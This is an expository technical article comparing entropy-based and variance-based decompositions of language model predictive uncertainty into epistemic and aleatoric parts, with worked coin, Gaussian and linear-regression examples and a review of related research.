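# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in language model predictions: entropy and variance decompositions compared

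## What does it mean to split a language model's predictive uncertainty?

A language model predicts by assigning probabilities to the possible outputs, and those probabilities may spread over many outputs for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generates the outcome, and it would remain for someone who knew that process exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey of the distinction, gives coin flipping as the prototype of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further information helps predict the next toss, short of the position and speed of every particle. Researchers divide a prediction's uncertainty between these two sources using either entropy or variance, and the two formulations can give different results.

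A small regression task shows both sources of uncertainty. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) gave tasks of this kind to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model. The prompt contains 15 pairs of numbers (x, y) that lie roughly along a straight line, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict y. Predicting from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. The prediction for y might be wide because the 15 points are scattered far from their line, in which case the next point will probably be far from it too, wherever its x lies. Or the points might be close to the line but the new x far outside their range, where a small error in the slope becomes a large error in y. More examples would reduce the uncertainty about the slope but not the scatter.

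Linear regression is a simple numerical example of this. Let the rule be y = θx + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the slope θ is unknown. (*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, $\mathrm{Var}[y]=\mathbb{E}[(y-\mathbb{E}[y])^2]$; a fair coin scored 0 or 1 has variance 0.25.) After n examples whose x values have an average square of 1, and with no prior information about the slope, the prediction at a new x has variance $1 + x^2/n$. With 15 examples, the variance is 1.07 at x = 1 and 7.67 at x = 10. With 150 examples, it is 1.01 and 1.67. The term $x^2/n$ is epistemic and shrinks as examples are added, while the 1 is aleatoric and stays constant. Jayasekera and colleagues saw the same pattern in the language model. Their epistemic estimate was lowest near the examples and grew with distance from them, while their aleatoric estimate hardly changed along the line.

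### Definitions

The *predictive distribution* $p(y\mid x, D)$ is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible outputs y for an input x, given the data D. A *hypothesis* θ is a possible account of how outputs arise from inputs, such as a particular slope. The *posterior* $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the probability of each hypothesis given the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the hypothesis's probability before seeing the data (the *prior*) times the probability of the data under that hypothesis: $p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$.

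Coins keep the arithmetic easy. A box holds equal numbers of two sorts of coin: one sort lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. The posterior is now 0.9 for the heads-heavy sort and 0.1 for the tails-heavy sort. The prediction for the next toss is the average of the hypotheses' own predictions, with the posterior as weights:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

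With two hypotheses the integral is a sum, and the probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Epistemic uncertainty enters a prediction through this averaging. A broad posterior widens the predictive distribution, and the widening disappears as data concentrate the posterior on one hypothesis.

*Entropy* measures spread using only the outcomes' probabilities. It is defined as $H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ and measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the 90% coin has 0.325, and a two-headed coin has 0. For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral over the probability density. The result, *differential entropy*, can be negative and depends on the quantity's units. A Gaussian (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ has differential entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is 1.42 nats for σ = 1 and −0.88 nats for σ =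 0.1. If the second Gaussian describes a length in metres, expressing that length in centimetres raises its differential entropy to 3.72 nats.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q. It is zero only when the two are identical. The divergence of the 90% coin from a fair coin is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats.

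*Mutual information* is the expected drop in the entropy of y on learning which hypothesis is true, $I[y;\theta]=H[y]-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid\theta]\big]$. The first toss of a coin from the box has entropy 0.693 nats, or 0.325 if we know which sort of coin it is. The mutual information is therefore 0.368 nats, which equals the divergence above because mutual information is itself an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jayasekera and colleagues write it as such an average in two ways. The first averages how far each hypothesis's prediction lies from the pooled prediction, so it measures disagreement. The second averages how far the posterior would move on seeing y, so it is the expected information gain from one more observation. Mutual information is the measure of epistemic uncertainty in the entropy formulation, while the variance formulation uses the variance of the hypotheses'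 means.

### Why a single prediction cannot reveal the split

Computing any of these quantities requires the hypotheses and their posterior as well as the predictive distribution. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) show why in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, using two more coins. Coin A is fair, while coin B always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. The forecast for the first toss is 50:50 for both coins. After a thousand tosses of coin A the forecast is still 50:50, whereas one toss of coin B reveals how every later toss will land. Before the first toss, the mutual information is therefore 0 for A and 0.693 nats for B, despite their identical predictive distributions.

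Numerical outputs have the same problem. If the posterior for a mean θ is Gaussian with variance σ², and the noise around that mean is Gaussian with variance τ², the prediction is Gaussian with variance σ² + τ². A predictive variance of 5 could come from σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, from σ² = 1 and τ² = 4, or from any other pair of variances that adds up to 5.

Joint predictions about several outcomes can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and that gives each label probability 0.5. Suppose the network instead predicts the labels that two people will give the same drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, each of the four combinations should get 0.25. If the network only lacks training data, the two matching combinations should get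 0.5 each and the mixed ones zero, because the first label determines the second. Osband and colleagues also prove that there are decision problems in which a predictor scores very well on single outcomes but leads to actions no better than random guessing, while good joint predictions always lead to near-optimal actions. In the Gaussian case, the equivalent is to average a long run of generated future outcomes. The noise cancels, and the remaining variance of the average is σ².

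Such joint predictions are hard to learn. For regression, *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on ordinary data, with one y for each x, can recover only the total uncertainty. Separating the epistemic and aleatoric parts requires either two outputs observed at the same x or an assumption about how the data arise. The 15-pair prompt need not repeat any x, so the separation there depends largely on the assumption that the data follow a straight line with constant scatter.

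### How firm the boundary is

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ, and they give different results for coin B. Measured by mutual information, its epistemic uncertainty is as large as a coin's can be, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* contrasts this with definitions based on how many hypotheses remain plausible. Under those definitions, coin B's epistemic uncertainty is close to zero because only two hypotheses remain. The entropy and variance formulations both measure disagreement between hypotheses.

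More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty only if the data are of the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the training data carry no information about a hidden fact on which the prediction depends. The mutual information stays at ln 2 no matter how many such data are added, but one observation at a different input reveals the fact exactly. Similarly, if the line in the 15-pair task might bend somewhere beyond the range of the examples, a thousand more examples from that range will not show whether it does.

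Aleatoric uncertainty can shrink when the inputs include more information about each case. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature and adding it to x may explain some of what had looked like noise. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split of predictive entropy a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the class of models. An estimate of either part therefore means little unless the reader knows which features and class of models it assumes.

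### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The coin box example specified its hypotheses. A language model has fixed weights and produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no explicit θ. Researchers usually justify speaking of a posterior by interpreting in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, an idea that goes back at least to Xie and colleagues in 2022. On this reading, the examples in the prompt narrow down a hidden task θ, and the model's output approximates the posterior-weighted average defined above. Here θ is the rule behind the examples, but it could also be something else, such as the model's weights.

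What would make the reading exact is *exchangeability*, the property that the order of the examples does not change their joint probability:

$$p(y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,y_{\sigma(n)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)})=p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

for every reordering σ. Tosses of a coin from the box have this property. Two heads and a tail have probability ½(0.9² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 0.9) = 0.045 in each of the three possible orders. The tosses are not independent, since an early head makes later heads more likely, but their order is irrelevant. De Finetti's theorem supplies the converse. If a sequence is exchangeable at every length, then there must exist some θ, with a prior, such that

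$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

If a language model's predictions were exchangeable, they would guarantee an implicit hypothesis, θ, even if nobody had built one into the model. For a coin, θ is the share of heads in an endless run of tosses. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) therefore equates epistemic uncertainty about θ with uncertainty about the long future sequence.

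Real language models meet the condition only approximately. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one of its consequences, the *martingale property*. If a model generates further examples and adds them to its prompt, its prediction should stay the same when averaged over many such runs, because the generated examples contain no new information. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model over 25 generated tosses (GPT-4 was the main exception), but departures were more frequent over 100 generated tosses. With Gaussian data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the reference.

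Those models are old now, and the failure may partly disappear as a run continues. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale property requires this settling, but settling doesn't prove that the property holds.

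Effects of example order are also easy to find. In *Order Matters* (2025), reshuffling a fixed set of examples changed accuracy about as much as swapping in different examples, across 15 models. For GPT-5 Nano, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.023 for reshuffling and 0.020 for swapping.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model's predictions diverge from the exact Bayesian ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear regression prompts with one input variable, the divergence for the next digit was 0.47 bits (0.33 nats) with 16 examples and 0.13 bits (0.09 nats) with 100. The approximation is therefore worse with fewer examples, which is also when epistemic uncertainty matters most. Even so, with 16 examples the model's prediction was closer to the Bayesian one than to a least-squares fit in 86% of cases. A least-squares fit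 leaves out uncertainty about the slope, the term $x^2/n$ in the opening example, so this result is decent evidence that the model's predictions reflect something like that term.

Newer models can do far better when they reason step by step. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave a range of models descriptions of eight fictional protein classes, with all the relevant probabilities, and asked for the posterior after each of up to six experiments. The answers were poor without reasoning but nearly exact with it, at least when the posterior had a simple formula. When it had none, Gemini-2.5-Pro came close by writing and running code. These results bear only indirectly on the split, because the prompt spelled out the hypotheses, whereas the decomposition needs coherent probabilities for outputs even when the prompt doesn't specify θ. A model might do the written calculation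 perfectly and still give next-token probabilities that change with the order of the examples. *Position* (2026) notes that prompting procedures designed to encourage exchangeability remove some of the violations.

### What the split is for

Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has observed 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. Paying to observe the other 50 is worthwhile if the uncertainty about the drug is mostly epistemic. If it is mostly aleatoric, the company would do better to record something else about each patient, such as a genetic predisposition. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about collecting data for a model: gathering new examples wherever total uncertainty is high can waste them on regions that are merely noisy. Similarly, an agent exploring options with unknown payoffs may return to an option because its rewards are erratic, even when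 it has little left to learn there.

Epistemic uncertainty can also flag unfamiliar inputs, since it tends to be high far from the examples, while a familiar question may be uncertain only because its answer is random. The split is less useful for deciding when to abstain. A system that can only answer or decline may need only the total uncertainty, because a wrong answer is equally harmful whether the uncertainty was epistemic or aleatoric. The source matters again once the system has other options. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists deferring, re-planning, asking and stopping among the choices open to an agent built on a language model. Asking a question helps only if the answer could reduce the uncertainty.

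## How do entropy and variance each make the split?

Both formulations measure the spread of the current prediction and count as aleatoric the spread that would remain, on average, if the true hypothesis θ were known. Every quantity depends on the input x and the data D, but the formulas omit both symbols for readability. Here $p(\theta)$ is the posterior, $p(y\mid\theta)$ is one hypothesis's prediction, and $p(y)$ is the pooled (posterior-averaged) prediction.

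### The entropic decomposition

The total uncertainty is $H[y]=-\int p(y)\ln p(y)\,dy$, or the matching sum for categories. The first $p(y)$ is an average over hypotheses, so the whole expression is an average too:

$$H[y]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[-\int p(y\mid\theta)\,\ln p(y)\,dy\Big].$$

The next step is to rewrite the logarithm as

$$-\ln p(y)=-\ln p(y\mid\theta)+\ln\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)} .$$

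Averaged over y, the first piece is the entropy of the hypothesis's own prediction, and the second is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled prediction. Therefore

$$H[y]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(y\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(y)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic: }I(y;\theta)} .$$

Learning θ can raise the entropy of y in a particular case, but not on average, because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.9 to a coin being two-headed and 0.1 to it being fair. The pooled probability of heads is 0.95, so the entropy of y is 0.199 nats. Learning that the coin is fair raises the entropy to 0.693 nats, but the posterior average over the two hypotheses is only 0.069 nats.

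This is the disagreement reading of mutual information, which is zero only if every hypothesis with some posterior probability makes the same prediction. Bayes' rule turns it into the other reading, the expected information gain about θ, because $p(y\mid\theta)/p(y)=p(\theta\mid y)/p(\theta)$. Substituting the right-hand ratio into the epistemic term gives

$$I(y;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(\theta\mid y)\,\|\,p(\theta)]\big]=H[\theta]-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\theta\mid y]\big].$$

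For the box of 90% and 10% coins, the mutual information is the same whether we calculate it from the next toss or from θ. After one head, the next toss has a 0.82 probability of heads and an entropy of 0.471 nats. Either type of coin has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.146. The posterior over θ, which gives the 90% coin a probability of 0.9 and the 10% coin 0.1, also has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Another head would lower this to 0.066, while a tail would make the two types equally likely and raise it to 0.693. Weighted by 0.82 and 0.18, the expected entropy is 0.179, which is again 0.146 lower than the current entropy. A tail would leave an observer less sure about the coin, but the expected information gain is still positive.

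### The variance decomposition

Let $\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]$ be the mean under one hypothesis and $\bar\mu=\mathbb{E}[y]$ the mean of the pooled prediction. The distance of an outcome from the pooled mean has two parts:

$$y-\bar\mu=\big(y-\mu(\theta)\big)+\big(\mu(\theta)-\bar\mu\big).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the two squared parts plus a cross term, $2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(\theta))(\mu(\theta)-\bar\mu)\big]$. For any fixed θ the second factor is a constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is the law of total variance:

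$$\mathrm{Var}[y]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The identity behind this split needs only a finite variance, although Gillis and Trappenberg list a Gaussian assumption among the split's limitations. Actuaries use the same two terms to set insurance premiums and call them the "expected value of the process variance" and the "variance of the hypothetical means".

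Epistemic variance is the average squared distance of each hypothesis's mean from the pooled mean. Like mutual information, it measures disagreement between hypotheses, but only about the mean. It also equals half the average squared difference between the means of two hypotheses drawn independently from the posterior, so comparing hypotheses with each other or with the pool gives the same answer. Divergences lack this property. For example, Gillis and Trappenberg describe a measure that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of hypotheses, which gives an upper bound on the mutual information.

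### Two Gaussian hypotheses

Suppose two straight lines fit the examples in a prompt equally well, and each has posterior probability 0.5. At the new x, one line predicts that y follows N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other predicts that y follows N(2,1).

Both hypotheses have variance 1, so the aleatoric variance is 1. The pooled mean is 1, and each hypothesis's mean is 1 away from it, so the epistemic variance is also 1. The total variance is 2.

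For entropy, each hypothesis has $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)=1.419$ nats, which is the aleatoric part. The pooled density is an equal mixture of the two bell curves, and its entropy has no closed formula. By symmetry, though, both hypotheses diverge equally from the pool, so one of them is enough:

$$I(y;\theta)=\ln 2-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim N(0,1)}\big[\ln(1+e^{2y-2})\big]=0.693-0.356=0.337 .$$

The total is 1.419 + 0.337 = 1.756 nats. Identifying the right line for certain takes ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information, and one observation is expected to provide 0.337, about half of that. The actual amount depends on the outcome. A 1 leaves the posterior at 50:50, a 0 raises the first line's probability to 88%, and a 3 raises the second's to 98%.

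Epistemic variance, unlike mutual information, cannot be read as the information gained about θ by observing y. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning θ reduces the entropy of y by as much, on average, as observing y reduces the entropy of θ. Epistemic variance measures only how much learning θ would reduce the variance of y, on average. Learning which line is right would cut the variance of y by 1, from 2 to 1, while observing y would cut the variance of the unknown mean by only 0.55 on average, from 1 to 0.45.

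Variance also has squared units. If y is a length in metres, the total is 2 square metres. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) suggests taking square roots to avoid this, but then the parts no longer add up to the total. The two components are each 1 metre, and the total is 1.41 metres.

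Researchers often approximate the posterior with an ensemble of $M$ separately trained models. If model $m$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the aleatoric variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ and the epistemic variance is the average of $(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$, where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_m$. For entropy, the aleatoric part is the average of the models' individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus that aleatoric part.

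*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for Gaussian ensembles that averages the models' parameters instead of their distributions. It compares each model with a single Gaussian whose mean and variance are the ensemble's averages. For the two lines, that Gaussian is N(1,1), and the average divergence from it is 0.5 nats, while the mutual information is 0.337. With means of 0 and 4, the formula would give 2 nats, although the mutual information can't exceed 0.693 with only two equally likely hypotheses. The formula needs no numerical integration, but it gives only an upper bound on the mutual information, which is loose when the models disagree strongly.

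### Entropy and variance as expected losses

A total of 2 and a total of 1.756 nats are both expected losses. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) defines the three quantities for any loss function. Total uncertainty is the smallest expected loss a forecaster can achieve without knowing θ. Aleatoric uncertainty is the smallest expected loss for a forecaster who knows θ, averaged over the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, the extra expected loss from not knowing θ.

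Sale and colleagues apply the definition to yes/no outcomes, but it also works for numbers. Under squared error, the best single guess for the two lines is 1, with an expected loss of 2. A forecaster who knew the line would guess its mean and expect a loss of 1. Under log-loss, the forecaster states a whole distribution and loses $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability (or density) assigned to the actual outcome. The best choice is the pooled prediction, with an expected loss of 1.756 nats, compared with 1.419 for a forecaster who knows the line.

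Choosing between entropy and variance also means choosing how to measure error. Variance corresponds to squared error, which is based on the distance between a point estimate and the outcome. Entropy corresponds to log-loss, which is based on the probability that the stated distribution gave the outcome, so distance does not affect it.

### Predicting categories

Entropy is computed from probabilities alone, so its decomposition applies unchanged when a language model chooses among labels. Variance also requires numerical outcomes, and labels such as "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" have no mean. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would make the variance depend on an arbitrary order. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore use the variance decomposition only when y is a real number.

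The alternative is to treat each label as a separate yes/no question. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the outcome is label k and 0 otherwise, and let $p_k$ be the label's probability under θ, with pooled value $\bar p_k$. A yes/no variable with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the law of total variance becomes

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_k]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

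The right-hand side expands to $\bar p_k-\mathbb{E}[p_k^2]+\mathbb{E}[p_k^2]-\bar p_k^2$, which equals the left-hand side. For heads on the first toss from the coin box, the equation is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

Sale and colleagues sum the per-label results. The total is $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, the probability that two independent draws from the pooled prediction give different labels. *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) splits the full covariance matrix of the label indicators, whose diagonal contains the same per-label variances. The off-diagonal entries show which pairs of labels shift probability between them as θ changes.

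As an example, two equally likely hypotheses assign probabilities to a question's three possible answers, A, B and C. The first assigns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second assigns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Label | Pooled probability | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Share of mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.096 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.127 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
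| Sum | 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.223 |

The last column uses an exact formula from *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), in which label k contributes $\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_k\ln(p_k/\bar p_k)]$ to the mutual information. The two hypotheses differ by 0.6 on both A and B, so the two labels contribute equally to the epistemic variance. B contributes more to the mutual information because moving from 0.1 to 0.7 is a larger proportional change than moving from 0.2 to 0.8.

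Researchers disagree about whether that sensitivity is a merit. Sale and colleagues consider it an advantage of variance that its epistemic part stays the same when all the hypotheses' probabilities shift by the same amount. Two hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic variance of 0.01, and so do two that put it at 0.05 and 0.25. The mutual information, however, is 0.020 nats for the first pair and 0.042 nats for the second. If epistemic uncertainty is about how far apart the hypotheses are, this change looks like a defect of entropy.

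Toure and Stephens object that the same property hides disagreement about rare labels. The variance of $p_k$ cannot exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, so a label with a pooled probability of 0.01 can contribute at most 0.0099, however much the hypotheses disagree about it. They therefore propose scoring each label by $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]/(2\bar p_k)$, which approximates its share of the mutual information. The approximation becomes unreliable when the distribution of $p_k$ is very lopsided, and the exact share also shrinks towards zero as the label becomes rarer.

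They tested the score on grading diabetic eye disease from a pool of 39,970 photographs, where the system could pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Ranking cases by the score for the serious grades lowered the rate of missed serious disease among the cases the system kept. The improvement, summarised across deferral rates, was 34.7% over mutual information and 56.2% over variance. Part of the gain over mutual information may come from focusing on the serious grades, since mutual information sums over all grades.

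The choice between variance and entropy may make little difference on tasks where no label matters more than another. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five image classifiers and measured how well epistemic uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the familiar images were of clothing and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits, variance scored 0.882 and mutual information, the entropy-based measure, scored 0.895. With everyday objects as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, variance scored 0.761 and mutual information 0.760.

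*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses label-wise variance for language models, choosing it because it avoids several objections to mutual information, including the one about shifts. The paper estimates the aleatoric part as p(1 − p), where p is the probability from the model's single set of weights, and assumes that p equals the average over the posterior. If that assumption holds, p(1 − p) is the *total* variance by the identity above, so the estimate exceeds the true aleatoric part by exactly the epistemic variance. This error is small when the hypotheses nearly agree, but for the first toss from the coin box the estimate would be 0.25 instead of 0.09.

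### Ordered categories

Ratings such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no fixed distances between them. Entropy and label-wise variance don't depend on that order. A prediction split evenly between one star and five stars has the same entropy (0.693 nats) and the same label-wise variance (0.5) as one split evenly between three and four stars. Ordinary variance, with the stars coded 1 to 5, is 4 for the first prediction and 0.25 for the second.

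*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out that such a coding assumes equal distances between neighbouring categories, which is often hard to defend. The assumption affects the split as well as the total. Suppose one hypothesis gives "poor" and "fair" 50% each, and an equally likely one gives "good" for certain. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, the aleatoric variance is 0.125 and the epistemic variance is 0.5625, or 82% of the total. If "fair" is much closer to "good" than to "poor" and the codes are 1, 4 and 5, the epistemic share falls to 58%. The epistemic share of the entropy is 67% under any coding.

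As an alternative, Haas and Hüllermeier turn the scale into yes/no questions about whether the outcome lies above each level. They apply entropy or p(1 − p) to each question and add up the results. With p(1 − p), the one-or-five-star prediction scores 1 and the three-or-four-star prediction 0.25. This method needs no codes, but the p(1 − p) version still counts every step equally. It equals half the expected absolute distance between two independent draws when neighbouring categories are one unit apart, whereas variance uses squared distances.

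They compared the measures on 23 datasets, using ensembles of ten gradient-boosted tree models (predictors built from many small decision trees) and removing the most uncertain predictions first. With results for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty combined, distance-based measures were significantly better at reducing the average error size. No measure was significantly better than another at reducing the number of errors. Entropy-based measures were better at detecting inputs from a different dataset, where the order of the labels doesn't matter.

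### Where the two formulations came from

Mutual information entered this literature through *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace the idea of choosing data by information gain to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work. David MacKay and others had applied the idea directly, by computing how much each candidate example would reduce the entropy of the model's parameters. This takes a lot of computation, because the parameters may have very many dimensions and every possible label for every candidate example requires its own updated posterior.

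Houlsby and colleagues used the symmetry of mutual information to rewrite the calculation in terms of output entropies, $H[y]-\mathbb{E}_\theta[H[y\mid\theta]]$. This needs only the current posterior, and the entropies are easy to compute for a yes/no label. The rule selects inputs where the pooled prediction is uncertain but the individual hypotheses are confident, so they named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, used only the first term. That works if the noise is the same for every input, because the second term is then constant. Otherwise it can waste labels on noisy inputs.

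In a 2018 machine learning conference paper, Depeweg and colleagues presented the entropy and variance decompositions side by side and labelled the parts epistemic and aleatoric. Their model was a Bayesian neural network, which has a posterior over its weights, with an additional random input to represent complicated noise. Fixing the weights and letting the random input vary gives the aleatoric part. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), had already connected such a decomposition to active learning. Neither decomposition was mathematically new, and researchers differ on whom to credit for the variance version. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute its use in regression to a 2017 paper on ensembles by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

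Experiments by Depeweg and colleagues show that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can help in choosing new training data. In one task, the noise was heteroscedastic (its size varied with the input) and the training inputs were concentrated in three clusters. The epistemic estimate rose in the gaps between the clusters, but total entropy did not distinguish them. Choosing new data by mutual information instead of total entropy raised the average log-likelihood on test data (higher is better) from −1.92 to −1.79 in this task and from 0.57 to 1.18 in a simulated control task. In a third task, where the noise distribution had two peaks, the scores were nearly equal at −2.06 and −2.04, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose together in the region with little data.

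## When do the two formulations agree on a regression task?

The entropy and variance decompositions rank inputs identically by epistemic uncertainty when the posterior over the mean is Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with a known variance that is the same for every input. A single formula then converts either epistemic measure into the other. Otherwise, only approximations and inequalities relate the two.

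### The logarithmic link

Let $V_a$ be the noise variance and $V_e$ the variance of the posterior over the mean. These are the aleatoric and epistemic variances. The prediction is Gaussian with variance $V_a+V_e$, while each hypothesis on its own predicts a Gaussian with variance $V_a$. By the formula for a Gaussian's entropy, the mutual information is

$$I(y;\theta)=\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,(V_a+V_e)\big)-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,V_a\big)=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{V_e}{V_a}\Big).$$

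If $V_a$ is the same for every input, the right-hand side increases with $V_e$, so the two measures rank inputs in the same order, but they grow at different rates. When $V_e$ is small compared with $V_a$, the mutual information is close to $V_e/(2V_a)$, so doubling $V_e$ roughly doubles the mutual information. When $V_e$ is much larger than $V_a$, quadrupling $V_e$ adds only about ln 2 = 0.693 nats.

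The mutual information also depends only on the epistemic share of the total variance, $s=V_e/(V_a+V_e)$, since the formula can be written as $I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-s)$. A prediction whose variance is half epistemic has a mutual information of 0.347 nats, whatever the units of y.

### Linear regression

Bayesian linear regression satisfies both conditions exactly. Jayasekera and colleagues give its epistemic variance as $V_e=\mathbf{x}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mathbf{x}$, with $\Lambda=\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}/V_a+\lambda\mathbf{I}$. The rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the example inputs, and λ measures how tightly the prior holds the coefficients near zero. A flat prior has λ = 0. For a straight line with an unknown intercept and slope, each input vector is (1, x), and the expression simplifies to

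$$V_e(x)=V_a\left[\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{n\,s_x^2}\right],$$

where $\bar x$ and $s_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the n example inputs. The first term comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the centre of the examples, and the second from uncertainty about its slope.

Suppose 15 examples have x values with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the noise has standard deviation 2. Then $V_a=4$ and $V_e=\big(4+(x-1)^2\big)/15$.

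| x | Distance from the examples' mean | Epistemic variance | Epistemic share of variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 6% | 0.032 |
| −3 | 4 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.144 |
| −7 | 8 | 4.53 | 53% | 0.379 |
| −15 | 16 | 17.33 | 81% | 0.837 |
| −31 | 32 | 68.53 | 94% | 1.449 |

Both measures rise all the way down the table, but between x = 1 and x = −15 the epistemic variance grows 65-fold and the mutual information only 26-fold. The mutual information is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which one more observation would reduce the variance of the mean. At x = −15, an observation would reduce that variance from 17.33 to 3.25, a factor of 5.33, so the mutual information is 0.837. At x = −31, an observation would remove far more variance, but the factor is only 18.1 because noise in the observation would still leave a variance of 3.78.

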